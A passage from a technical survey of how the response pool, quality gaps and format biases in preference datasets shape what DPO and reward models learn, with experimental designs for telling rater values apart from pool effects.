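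Their rule pairs the highest-scoring of all the samples, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of five random samples, as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual recipe. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only about 1.2 below. The rejected response's exact position probably matters less than avoiding the very lowest scores.

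*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* varies the gap by changing which models write the responses. The researchers paired responses from every combination of two among seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. They trained a separate copy of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 resulting datasets. The trained models' average scores on 11 benchmarks rose with the average quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

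Two datasets made the model being trained worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that training taught the model to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

### Is it the gap or the chosen response?

A wider gap often comes with a better chosen response, so it's hard to tell which one helped. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two separately, also starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they used a reward model to label five responses as best, high, medium, low and worst. Pairing the best with the worst gave a win rate of 36.5%. The table shows what happened when they replaced one response in that pair.

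| Quality of the replacement | Replacing the rejected response | Replacing the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |

The quality of the chosen response mattered much more than the size of the gap. In a further test, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

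They conclude that the chosen responses effectively limit what the model can learn. Results from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* contradict this. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. That is about the same as its score with Pan and colleagues' best pairs, although the 3-billion-parameter model itself scored only 17.8.

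The two results could both hold if the quality of the chosen response matters mainly when it is below that of the model being trained. In the Qwen experiments, improving the chosen responses beyond that level brought little gain. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, so many of its poorer responses may fall below that level.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, found that clear prompts raise the quality of both the best and the worst sampled responses. They argue that obviously bad rejected responses make pairs too easy, so $u$ grows quickly and the updates shrink. When either of two sampled responses scored too low, they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt and sampled again. This raised the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model from 11.90% to 18.78%, and of a Mistral-7B model from 12.95% to 14.60%. The gains were less consistent over several rounds of training, and some scores fell.

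Rewriting prompts improves the chosen responses too, so these gains don't show that better rejected responses were responsible.

### Differences unrelated to quality

Responses from two different models can differ in style, length and format as well as quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the total difference is wanted:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_{\text{reward}}) - 0.5}{\Delta_{\text{edit}} + \Delta_{\text{prob}} + 1}.$$

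Here $\Delta_{\text{reward}}$ is the difference in reward-model scores, $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $\Delta_{\text{prob}}$ is the difference in their log-probabilities under the starting model. Doubling a small quality gap roughly doubles the measure, but the measure hardly changes if the responses also become twice as far apart.

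They compared several sources of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two of the models they trained.

| Source of the pairs | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| The model itself (on-policy) | 22.36% | 22.80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.89% | 24.57% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49% | 19.43% |
| Gemma and Mistral, with a reward model choosing | 14.13% | 20.01% |
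| Gemma and Mistral, with Gemma always chosen | 13.26% | 10.31% |

On-policy pairs were by far the best for one model and slightly worse than Gemma's pairs for the other. The comparison also favours pairs from a single model, because Huang and Goyal took the best and worst of five responses from that model but only one response from each model in the mixed pairs.

A small amount of on-policy data can help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

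Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, DCRM, which combines the reward difference with two measures of the distance between responses, had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The reward difference alone had a correlation of 0.43. The two distances had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55, so similarity between the responses predicted success almost as well as DCRM did. But selecting pairs for similarity alone worked less well. LLaMA-2's win rate was 14.81% when they chose the closest pairs regardless of reward, compared with 22.41% when they chose pairs by DCRM.

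Close pairs also have a disadvantage when training a reward model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the size of the update from one pair under the Bradley–Terry loss. For the layer that outputs the score, it is exactly

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert,$$

where $d$ is the chosen response's lead in score, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two responses inside the model. If the model misranks two pairs equally badly, but the responses in one pair are ten times further apart, that pair produces an update ten times as large. A similar relationship holds approximately for the rest of the model.

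A pair that differs only in one fatal bug may therefore have less influence than a pair that differs in tone and layout throughout. In RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues correct for this by giving close pairs more weight. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.41% to 80.71% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 71.70% to 76.93% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Gemma's accuracy on the other categories changed little.

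### Large gaps or small ones?

Pan and colleagues cite two earlier papers that favour large gaps and two, including *Finding the Sweet Spot*, that favour moderate ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because very small gaps usually did badly and widening an already moderate gap usually helped little. When a larger gap helped a lot, the chosen responses had often improved too.

The gaps are also hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues measured gaps among responses from one model, which share a style, while the Qwen experiments measured an average difference between two models. A wide gap between two models is more likely to come with differences unrelated to quality.

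The best pairs are probably ones with a clear difference in quality and few other differences. These are often the close pairs that produce weak updates in ordinary reward-model training, so it could be useful to test selecting pairs by DCRM and reweighting them as Xie and colleagues do.

### Which attributes does the model learn?

Most of these studies report benchmark scores, which show that one dataset worked better than another but not which attributes the model learned. AlpacaEval is especially hard to interpret because its judge favors certain formats. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75%. Controlling for length doesn't remove this preference, so a higher win rate may partly reflect more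 formatting.

In one experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* directly measured the learned attribute, the number of bold sections in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 bold sections per response before training.

| Training data | Bold sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| Two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| Three sections preferred to three | 6.1 |
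| Imitating responses with three sections, without pairs | 4.4 |

The model learned the direction of the difference within pairs and went far beyond anything in the data. When both responses in a pair had the same number of sections, the number the model produced hardly changed.

Huang and Goyal found something similar with ordinary data. They asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in each of 200 training pairs, and then between a model's answers before and after training. In the model they examined in detail, the features that differed most often in the training pairs, including irrelevant ones such as style, also tended to change most often in its answers. When Gemma's response was always the chosen one, the trained models adopted features of its style, such as using more emojis.

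A very small number of pairs can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those with lists or bold text. They added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on new pairs that differed only in format.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold text |
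|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

There were about 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few added pairs could have an effect because they supplied all the direct evidence about whether the format was good, and they all favoured it. In the other 99.3% of pairs, neither response had the format.

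In another experiment, the remedy was to remove every pair with lists or bold text. This deleted 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 83.1% to 75.5%.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often sample new responses from the improved model and train again. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. In its analysis, DPO raises a response's probability if it beats its opponents more often than the model currently predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. A response that never appears in the data gets no direct update, although training on a similar response can affect it. Sampling from the improved model adds good responses to the data that the original model rarely produced.

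The pool's quality spread also tends to narrow as the model improves. Pan and colleagues argue that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the model supplies the rejected ones, the quality gap between them shrinks as the model catches up. They don't measure this. For pairs in which both responses come from the model, simple arithmetic shows how a narrower spread could change which preferences the pairs reveal.

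Suppose 30% of a model's responses contain a serious error in the first round and 5% do in a later one, while half use headings in both rounds. If responses are paired at random, 42% of pairs in the first round have one response with an error and one without, but only 9.5% do in the later round. In both rounds, half the pairs differ in whether they use headings. The later labels therefore reveal more about headings and less about errors. Sampling more responses only partly prevents this, because the chance that five responses include both one with an error and one without still falls from 83% to 23%.

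Repeated rounds of training can also strengthen a preference for format. Using a reward model biased towards lists and bold text, Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each. The first smaller round produced about as much formatting as the single large one, and later rounds produced much more. This doesn't show that a narrowing pool was the cause, because the same biased reward model chose the winners in every round.

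Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of IPO showed how the pool can change a ranking, also study many rounds. Suppose a share $s$ of each pool comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source. The probability of response $i$ in the next round is then proportional to

$$(\pi^{t}_i)^{\alpha}\,(\pi^{\text{ref}}_i)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\lambda W_i},$$

where $W_i$ is its average win rate against the current pool and $\lambda$ controls the size of the update. If $\alpha$ is 0, training always stays close to the original reference model. If it is 1, training stays close to the latest model, wherever that has moved.

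If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model may never settle. Suppose each preference holds 70% of the time, and both the original reference and the fixed source treat the three responses equally. The conditions that Chen and colleagues prove then give these thresholds:

| $\alpha$ | Share from the latest model | Always settles if $\lambda$ is below | Keeps oscillating if $\lambda$ is above |
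|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Any above zero | No guarantee | 0 |

Mixing in data from a fixed source, making smaller updates and staying close to the original model all make training more stable.

If preferences are strongly transitive, training may collapse onto a single response. When $\alpha$ is 1, each round adds to the best response's advantage until it has nearly all the probability. A smaller $\alpha$ limits this but may still leave little variety. Under the update rule, the log-odds between two responses eventually shift by their difference in win rate times $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4, the difference in win rate stays at 0.05, and the original model gives the two responses equal probability. The better one eventually gets 55% of their combined probability if $\alpha$ is 0, and 88% if $\alpha$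 is 0.9.

When a model has collapsed, the two responses in an on-policy pair are nearly identical, so the labels reveal almost nothing about any attribute. Pairs from a fixed source would still vary, but using them doesn't prevent the collapse when $\alpha$ is 1.

Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds with sets of four responses from HelpSteer. Raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda s$ increased the average oscillation in sets with cycles and pushed the strongly transitive sets towards collapse. The simulations did not train a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran only three rounds, so real training may stop long before either problem becomes severe.

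## Which attributes appear decisive in existing preference datasets, and is the pool the reason?

A published preference dataset usually has one pool of responses and one group of raters. Researchers can work out which attributes predict its labels, but they have more trouble telling whether an attribute is predictive because raters care about it or because the responses happened to differ in it.

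### Letting the responses suggest the attributes

Most studies of preference data test attributes that researchers thought of in advance, such as length or flattery. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues extracted attributes from the responses themselves, in five steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
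3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Have a second model apply that description to 300 other pairs, and keep the feature only if the model's answers correlate with the feature's values.
5. Fit a logistic regression of the labels on the feature, holding the difference in length constant.

The first four steps identify the preferences a dataset can measure. They don't use the labels, so a developer could run them before paying for any judgements. Only the fifth step shows which preferences raters expressed.

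The table gives two of the larger effects in each of the seven datasets. The first number is the difference, in percentage points, between a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response and its win rate when it has less. A figure of −31 means that when lengths are equal, the response with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time. The second number is the share of pairs in which the feature is present.

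| Dataset | Source of the responses | Two of the larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two models answer a user, who votes | Refusing the request (−31; 16%), headings, lists and bold text (+19; 45%) |
| Community Alignment | Mostly one model, asked for several answers with diverse values | Prose instead of lists (−48; 16%), direct practical suggestions (+36; 24%) |
| PRISM | 21 models, told to write at most 50 words | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44; 23%), answering only "yes" (−32; 3%) |
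| HH-RLHF | Samples from early Anthropic models | Uncertainty or deflection (−14; 23%), engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14; 9%) |
| Reddit | Comments that people wrote under a post | Concise, direct advice (+31; 19%), a long explanation or anecdote (+29; 20%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Models of the Llama family | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34; 27%), a brief reply without explanation (−28; 16%) |
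| Tulu 3 | The model in training and other models | Coherent, fluent language (+43; 10%), answering the prompt directly (+41; 7%) |

Ignoring length, an attribute explains a share of the variation in labels roughly equal to its prevalence times the square of its effect. In Chatbot Arena, that share is $0.16 \times 0.31^2$, or 1.5%, for refusals and $0.45 \times 0.19^2$, or 1.6%, for formatting. The two look about equally important across the dataset, although a refusal matters much more in the pairs that contain one. The same arithmetic made accuracy seem unimportant in the narrow pool earlier.

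Accuracy is missing from the table because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They did so because correctness might dominate the labels for those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They also widened some of the gaps between compared responses. For PRISM they used only the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt, and for Reddit only pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many upvotes.

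The features also leave a lot unexplained in some datasets. On average they achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure is 93% for Chatbot Arena and only 30% for HH-RLHF.

### Attributes that come from the pool

Some entries in the table, such as PRISM's "yes" feature, are probably there because of how the responses were generated. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, they dropped 670 responses of fewer than three words, most of them one-word outputs from a single model. Without that model, the feature might not have appeared.

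In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) say they imposed the 50-word limit partly to stop length from confounding preferences. Short answers also leave little room for headings. None of PRISM's features describes headings or bold text, whereas such formatting differs in 45% of the Chatbot Arena pairs.

Of the seven datasets, only Tulu 3 has a feature for coherent language. Raters for the other six presumably dislike gibberish just as much, but they seldom see it.

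In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. Yet 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues doubt that they are hostile to the subject. The examples suggest that annotators instead rejected responses that raised sustainability unprompted. In one, someone asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommends renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A model that has to produce answers with diverse values will sometimes do this. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, also included one ordinary response from a Llama model in the first turn of each conversation. Raters could choose it over the value-laden answers, which may partly explain the strong preference for direct suggestions.

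A reward model trained on these labels could carry the dislike over to prompts where sustainability is relevant.

### Are there only 21 preferences?

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) argue that a small set of preferences covers most of what people want. They took 18,319 comparisons from an early release of Chatbot Arena data, told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

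The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons. The paper describes this as capturing more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people, but the figure doesn't measure how much people differ or how many choices the categories could predict.

Fifty people checked GPT-4o's reasons by looking at pairs and selecting why someone else had chosen the winner. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. The reasons are therefore plausible, but neither GPT-4o nor the checkers made the original choice.

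Vodrahalli and colleagues partly attribute the prominence of clarity, thoroughness and accuracy to the range of models in the data, from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. They also mention the large number of technical questions. Humour was rarely a reason for preferring a response to a computing question, but it was a much more common reason in the arts and humanities. If all the responses had come from equally strong models, accuracy would probably have appeared in fewer than 29% of comparisons.

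*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the seven-dataset study, also reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal in each of six datasets. This small number may reflect the responses as much as the raters. Movva and colleagues found, without using the preference labels, that a small number of features was enough to summarise how paired responses differ. People could have hundreds of distinct preferences and still reveal only a few when comparing such pairs.

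### A dataset with a known rule

Nobody knows the true weights that human raters give to each attribute. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents a legal dataset in which a published rule decides every comparison, which makes the influence of the pool easy to see.

The dataset starts from 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question appears with six sets of retrieved passages, three of which contain the evidence needed to answer it. Four models answered every version, which gave 2,400 responses and 3,600 possible pairs. A judge model labelled each response separately, and the rule then determined the winners.

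When the evidence is present, the rule ranks a response that attempts an answer above one that abstains. If both attempt an answer, it ranks them by faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness. When the evidence is missing, it compares responses only on whether they abstain. Discarding pairs that tie on every criterion left 1,220 pairs.

| What decided the pair | Pairs | Share |
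|---|---|---|
| Attempting an answer when the evidence was present | 610 | 50% |
| Abstaining when the evidence was missing | 347 | 28% |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 169 | 14% |
| Correctness | 56 | 5% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3% |

This judge's rule always ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one if both are equally faithful. Correctness decided just 56 pairs because few pairs tied on the earlier criteria and then differed in correctness. Someone who saw only the labels might therefore conclude that the judge gives little weight to the correctness of legal advice. The order of the criteria also matters, since a pair that differs in both faithfulness and correctness counts only towards faithfulness. But with the order fixed, the responses determine how often each attribute decides the preference.

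The choice of passages affects how often one response in a pair abstains while the other attempts an answer. When the evidence was missing, models correctly abstained 95% of the time if the passages were random, and 74% of the time if a keyword search had picked passages that looked relevant. If the models erred independently, 9.5% of pairs would be split this way with random passages and 38% with keyword-search passages. The real figures must be lower on average, because only 347 of the 1,800 pairs without evidence (19%) were split. Models probably tend to fail on the same questions.

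The dataset also shows how the apparent preference for an attribute can reverse even when the judging rule stays the same. Abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100. In pairs with one abstention, the longer response therefore nearly always won when the evidence was present, and the shorter one nearly always won when it was missing. Length is not part of the rule, but a dataset made only from prompts with the evidence would suggest that the judge strongly prefers long responses, and one made only from prompts without it would suggest a strong preference for short ones.

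Differences in length also affected training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original pairs raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Its accuracy reached 81.8% when Franzone and colleagues trained it on responses rewritten to be more similar in length, but they had rewritten the test pairs in the same way.

### Why preferences reverse between datasets

Similar reversals occur in human data. Movva and colleagues had a model mark twelve general features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on Chatbot Arena but had the largest negative effect of the twelve features in PRISM. Emphasising harms and negative consequences raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment.

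The pool could explain some of this. A joke that a Reddit user thought worth posting is probably funnier than one from an early chatbot, and the analysis doesn't measure how funny a joke is. But other explanations are just as plausible, because a preference dataset depends on three things. In the notation used earlier, Movva and colleagues write the probability of a record as

$$P(x)\cdot P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\cdot P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

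The three factors are the choice of prompts, the pool and how responses are paired, and the raters and their instructions. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in all three.

Refusals show how hard it is to separate the effect of the response pool from the effects of the requests, the instructions and the raters' values. On Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, whereas in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own requests, and many of the refused requests were for sexual stories. In part of HH-RLHF, raters had to pick the more harmful response, and the dataset records the other one as preferred. These different requests and instructions could produce the reversal even if both groups had the same values and saw equally varied responses.

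Chatbot Arena users also preferred responses with sexual content. This preference remained when the researchers removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), so it was not simply a side effect of users' dislike of refusals.

Annotators' preferences also differ when the pool stays the same. In Community Alignment, prose lowers the win rate by 48 points on average compared with lists, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. How much annotators dislike sustainability varies with their country and politics. Recruiting different annotators could therefore change these averages even if the responses stayed the same.

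### The closest contrasts

The comparison between PRISM and Community Alignment is better controlled than most, because raters in both received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the prompt, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether advice is optimistic or critical. Raters' judgements can't explain this contrast, because the method finds these features without using labels. The sampling policy is the most likely cause, but participants wrote many of the prompts, so the topics may differ too.

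PRISM also allows a comparison within conversations. In the first turn, each participant rated up to four responses from different models, and in later turns they rated two responses from the model they had liked best. Kirk and colleagues report that the later responses were more similar in style and content and received closer scores. Comparing the first turn with later ones could therefore show whether tone or length becomes more influential when the same raters judge a narrower pool. But follow-up prompts differ from opening ones, and every later response comes from a model the participant already favoured.

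Fixing the pool and changing the raters gives a sense of how much the raters matter. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure how strongly preferences favour a trait by its "strength",

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and $\kappa$ is how far the labels agree with the trait beyond chance. In a dataset called MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs. The strength of verbosity ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 across these raters. On Chatbot Arena it was 0.16.

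Changing the rater therefore moved the figure by at most 0.08, while changing the whole dataset moved it by 0.14 to 0.22. Differences between raters are thus less likely to be the main cause, though none of the MultiPref raters was a user judging answers to their own question. Relevance alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, if the more verbose response wins 70% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.4, and the strength is 0.36 if responses differ in verbosity in 90% of pairs and 0.16 if they differ in 40%.

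Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether the response pool affects which attributes appear decisive. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses that the Llama model generated jointly when instructed to represent diverse values. The same GPT-4o judge labelled all three sets by choosing the response that better expressed a given value, such as traditional or secular values.

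They then fine-tuned models on the labels and checked how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The win rate stayed close to chance with either of the first two sets but reached about 70% to 90% with the third. The prompts, judge and instructions were identical, so the difference must come from the responses. Even secular values, which models express by default, became easier to learn, because the judge could compare them with alternatives.

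This shows that the pool alone can determine whether a preference can be learned from the data. But the judge was instructed to favour one value, so the experiment doesn't show how people trade off attributes against each other. Testing that would take a crossed design, in which the same people judge pairs from several pools.

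## How can one tell the rater's values from the effect of the pool?

The most direct way is to have the same people judge responses to the same prompts from both a wide pool and a narrow one. Each person would judge the two pools in separate sessions, in random order. A few pairs, called anchor pairs, would appear in both sessions so that researchers could check whether the other responses in a session change how people judge the same pair.

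Researchers should also supply the prompts and assign them at random. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that raters who write their own prompts may differ in which answers they prefer as well as in what they ask about. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and prefer answers full of technical terms.

### What each explanation predicts

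In the running example, accuracy has a weight of 2 and format has a weight of 0.5. The differences in accuracy have a standard deviation of 2 in the wide pool and 0.1 in the narrow one, while the differences in format have a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose that in each anchor pair the responses are equal in format and one scores 0.2 points higher on accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the wide-pool result first, then the narrow-pool result.

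| What raters do | Accuracy's fitted weight | Accuracy's share of explained variance | More accurate response wins the anchor pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their weights fixed | 2, 2 | 98.5%, 13.8% | 60%, 60% |
| Relative thinking, using the session's range | 2, 5.5 | 98.5%, 55% | 60%, 75% |
| Focusing, using the session's range | 2, 0.1 | 98.5%, 0.04% | 60%, 50% |
| Use only the attribute that differs most in the pair | 1.9, 0.25 | 99.5%, 0.3% | 60%, 60% |

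The relative thinking row uses Somerville's estimate from the shopping experiment, and the last row uses a linear fit to the log-odds.

If accuracy's share falls but its weight doesn't change, the cause is statistical. If the weight changes and raters also judge the anchor pairs differently, the rest of the session is affecting their judgments, which is a context effect. If the weight changes but judgments of the anchor pairs don't, the cause probably lies within each pair. For example, raters may ignore small differences when a larger one is present.

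Researchers also don't have to measure the accuracy of the anchor pairs, because they compare each pair only with itself. There should be few anchor pairs, and the responses in each should be fairly close in quality, since large differences would widen the narrow pool.

A model that is too simple can produce a false context effect. Suppose headings add 0.8 to the score of an accurate answer but subtract 0.4 from an inaccurate one, because they make the error look authoritative. If both responses in a pair are always equally accurate, and half the pairs in the wide pool are accurate, the average weight on headings is about 0.2 in that pool. In a narrow pool of accurate answers, it is 0.8. A model with a term for the interaction between headings and accuracy would find the same effects in both pools.

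A model that gives each response a single score can fail in a similar way. In the earlier example of the concise, detailed and padded answers, its ranking changed with the share of padded answers, although raters' preferences stayed the same. If separate weights for each group of raters stay the same across pools while the single-score ranking changes, the single-score model is misspecified.

### How many judgements the test needs

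An attribute that barely varies takes many comparisons to study. Researchers would need roughly 300 comparisons from each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting the relative thinking in the table at the usual 5% significance level, and 1,000 for the focusing. A smaller change in accuracy's weight, from 2 to 2.5, would take about 14,000.

These figures assume independent judgements and perfect measurement of accuracy. Even a small measurement error can shrink accuracy's fitted weight in the narrow pool, as in the earlier example, and researchers could easily mistake that smaller weight for focusing.

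Anchor pairs avoid the measurement problem and need fewer judgements. Detecting the relative thinking would take about 150 anchor-pair judgements in each session, detecting the focusing would take about 430, and detecting the change from 2 to 2.5 would take about 6,600. If responses in the narrow pool never differ in accuracy, only anchor pairs can reveal anything about the weight the rater gives accuracy in that pool.

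### Getting more from one pool

Most datasets come from a single pool, so researchers have only partial remedies. The easiest is to publish the standard deviations and correlations of the attribute differences, along with the distribution of quality gaps, so that readers can convert standardised coefficients back into weights per unit.

It doesn't help with attributes that nobody measured, and there may be many. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to find 15 named dimensions on which language model responses differ. These dimensions together captured about 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings. A list of attributes can therefore leave out most of the variation, though raters may not care about most of what it omits.

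Researchers can also group pairs by the size of the quality gap and fit the weights separately in each group. If the weights are fixed, one point of format adds the same amount to the log-odds in every group, say 0.5. If format's weight is instead 1.2 among pairs with similar accuracy and 0.5 among the others, raters probably pay more attention to format when accuracy doesn't decide between the responses.

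The bands should be based on accuracy rather than overall quality. Among pairs that tie on overall quality, any response with better format must have worse accuracy, so format would seem to have no effect. Bands also can't show whether the other pairs in a session influenced a rater's choices, because raters saw pairs from all the bands mixed together.

Pairs edited to differ in one attribute can separate attributes that normally vary together. To show why this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, then varied the correlation between the two attributes in the training data.

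| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63, so an ordinary test on held-out pairs would miss most of the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences on responses in which researchers control such attributes.

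One efficient design uses four versions of a response: the original, one with an error corrected, one with headings added, and one with both changes. Comparing them shows whether headings matter more in accurate answers. But correcting an error may also change the response's length. Raters may also notice an error when it is the only difference between two responses but miss it in an ordinary pair, so edited pairs can overstate how much accuracy affects ordinary judgements.

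Ties and strength labels reduce the number of forced choices and separate slight preferences from strong ones. But they don't show whether two responses are similar or differ in ways that are hard to see. Raters may also use the scale differently depending on the session, calling an answer "much better" in a narrow pool when they would have called it "slightly better" in a wide one.

Absolute scores can shift with the session in the same way, but they are worth collecting alongside comparisons. In the tests described earlier, irrelevant rewrites changed scores less often than they changed comparisons.

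One can also ask raters which differences mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, the model predicted new choices better when it was limited to named dimensions, and the corrections could improve its predictions further. The experiments didn't cover written answers from assistants. Because Wu's participants often justified choices they hadn't made, it makes sense to test such corrections against later choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

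### Reweighting

If a dataset contains the right pairs in the wrong proportions, researchers can weight each comparison by

$$w_{ij} = \frac{q^*_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is how often the pair occurs in the data and $q^*_{ij}$ is how often it would occur in the target comparison distribution.

Suppose concise, detailed and padded answers make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the pool. Leaving out pairs of identical answers, 69% of comparisons are between concise and detailed answers, about 15% are between concise and padded ones, and about 15% are between detailed and padded ones. To give the three kinds of comparison equal total weight, researchers would multiply the weight of each concise-detailed comparison by 0.48 and that of each other comparison by 2.17. The fitted model would then rank the detailed answer first, as it does when the three answers are equally common. Reweighting only reproduces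 the ranking that the target pool would have given, and doesn't make that ranking more correct.

The larger weights make the estimates noisier. By a standard approximation, 10,000 weighted comparisons would give about as much precision as 6,200 unweighted ones. If padded answers made up only 1% of the pool, the equivalent number would fall below 900. If padded answers never appeared, $q_{ij}$ would be zero for two of the three pairs, and weighting could not make up for the missing judgements.

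The condition that fails here is called positivity in causal inference, and it means that every combination of interest has some chance of occurring. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the data don't have to contain the exact texts, as long as they contain every combination of the attributes that affect preferences. A model can then learn from other texts with the same attributes.

To test what happens when combinations are missing, they also trained three kinds of reward model on data in which raters judged helpfulness only on one type of prompt and harmlessness only on another. When they swapped the criteria between the two types of prompt, all three models were right slightly less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding some of the missing combinations to the training data helped all three.

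### Designing the comparisons in advance

Optimal design chooses pairs before anyone labels them. A D-optimal design, the most common kind, maximises

$$\log\det\sum_i \pi_i\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

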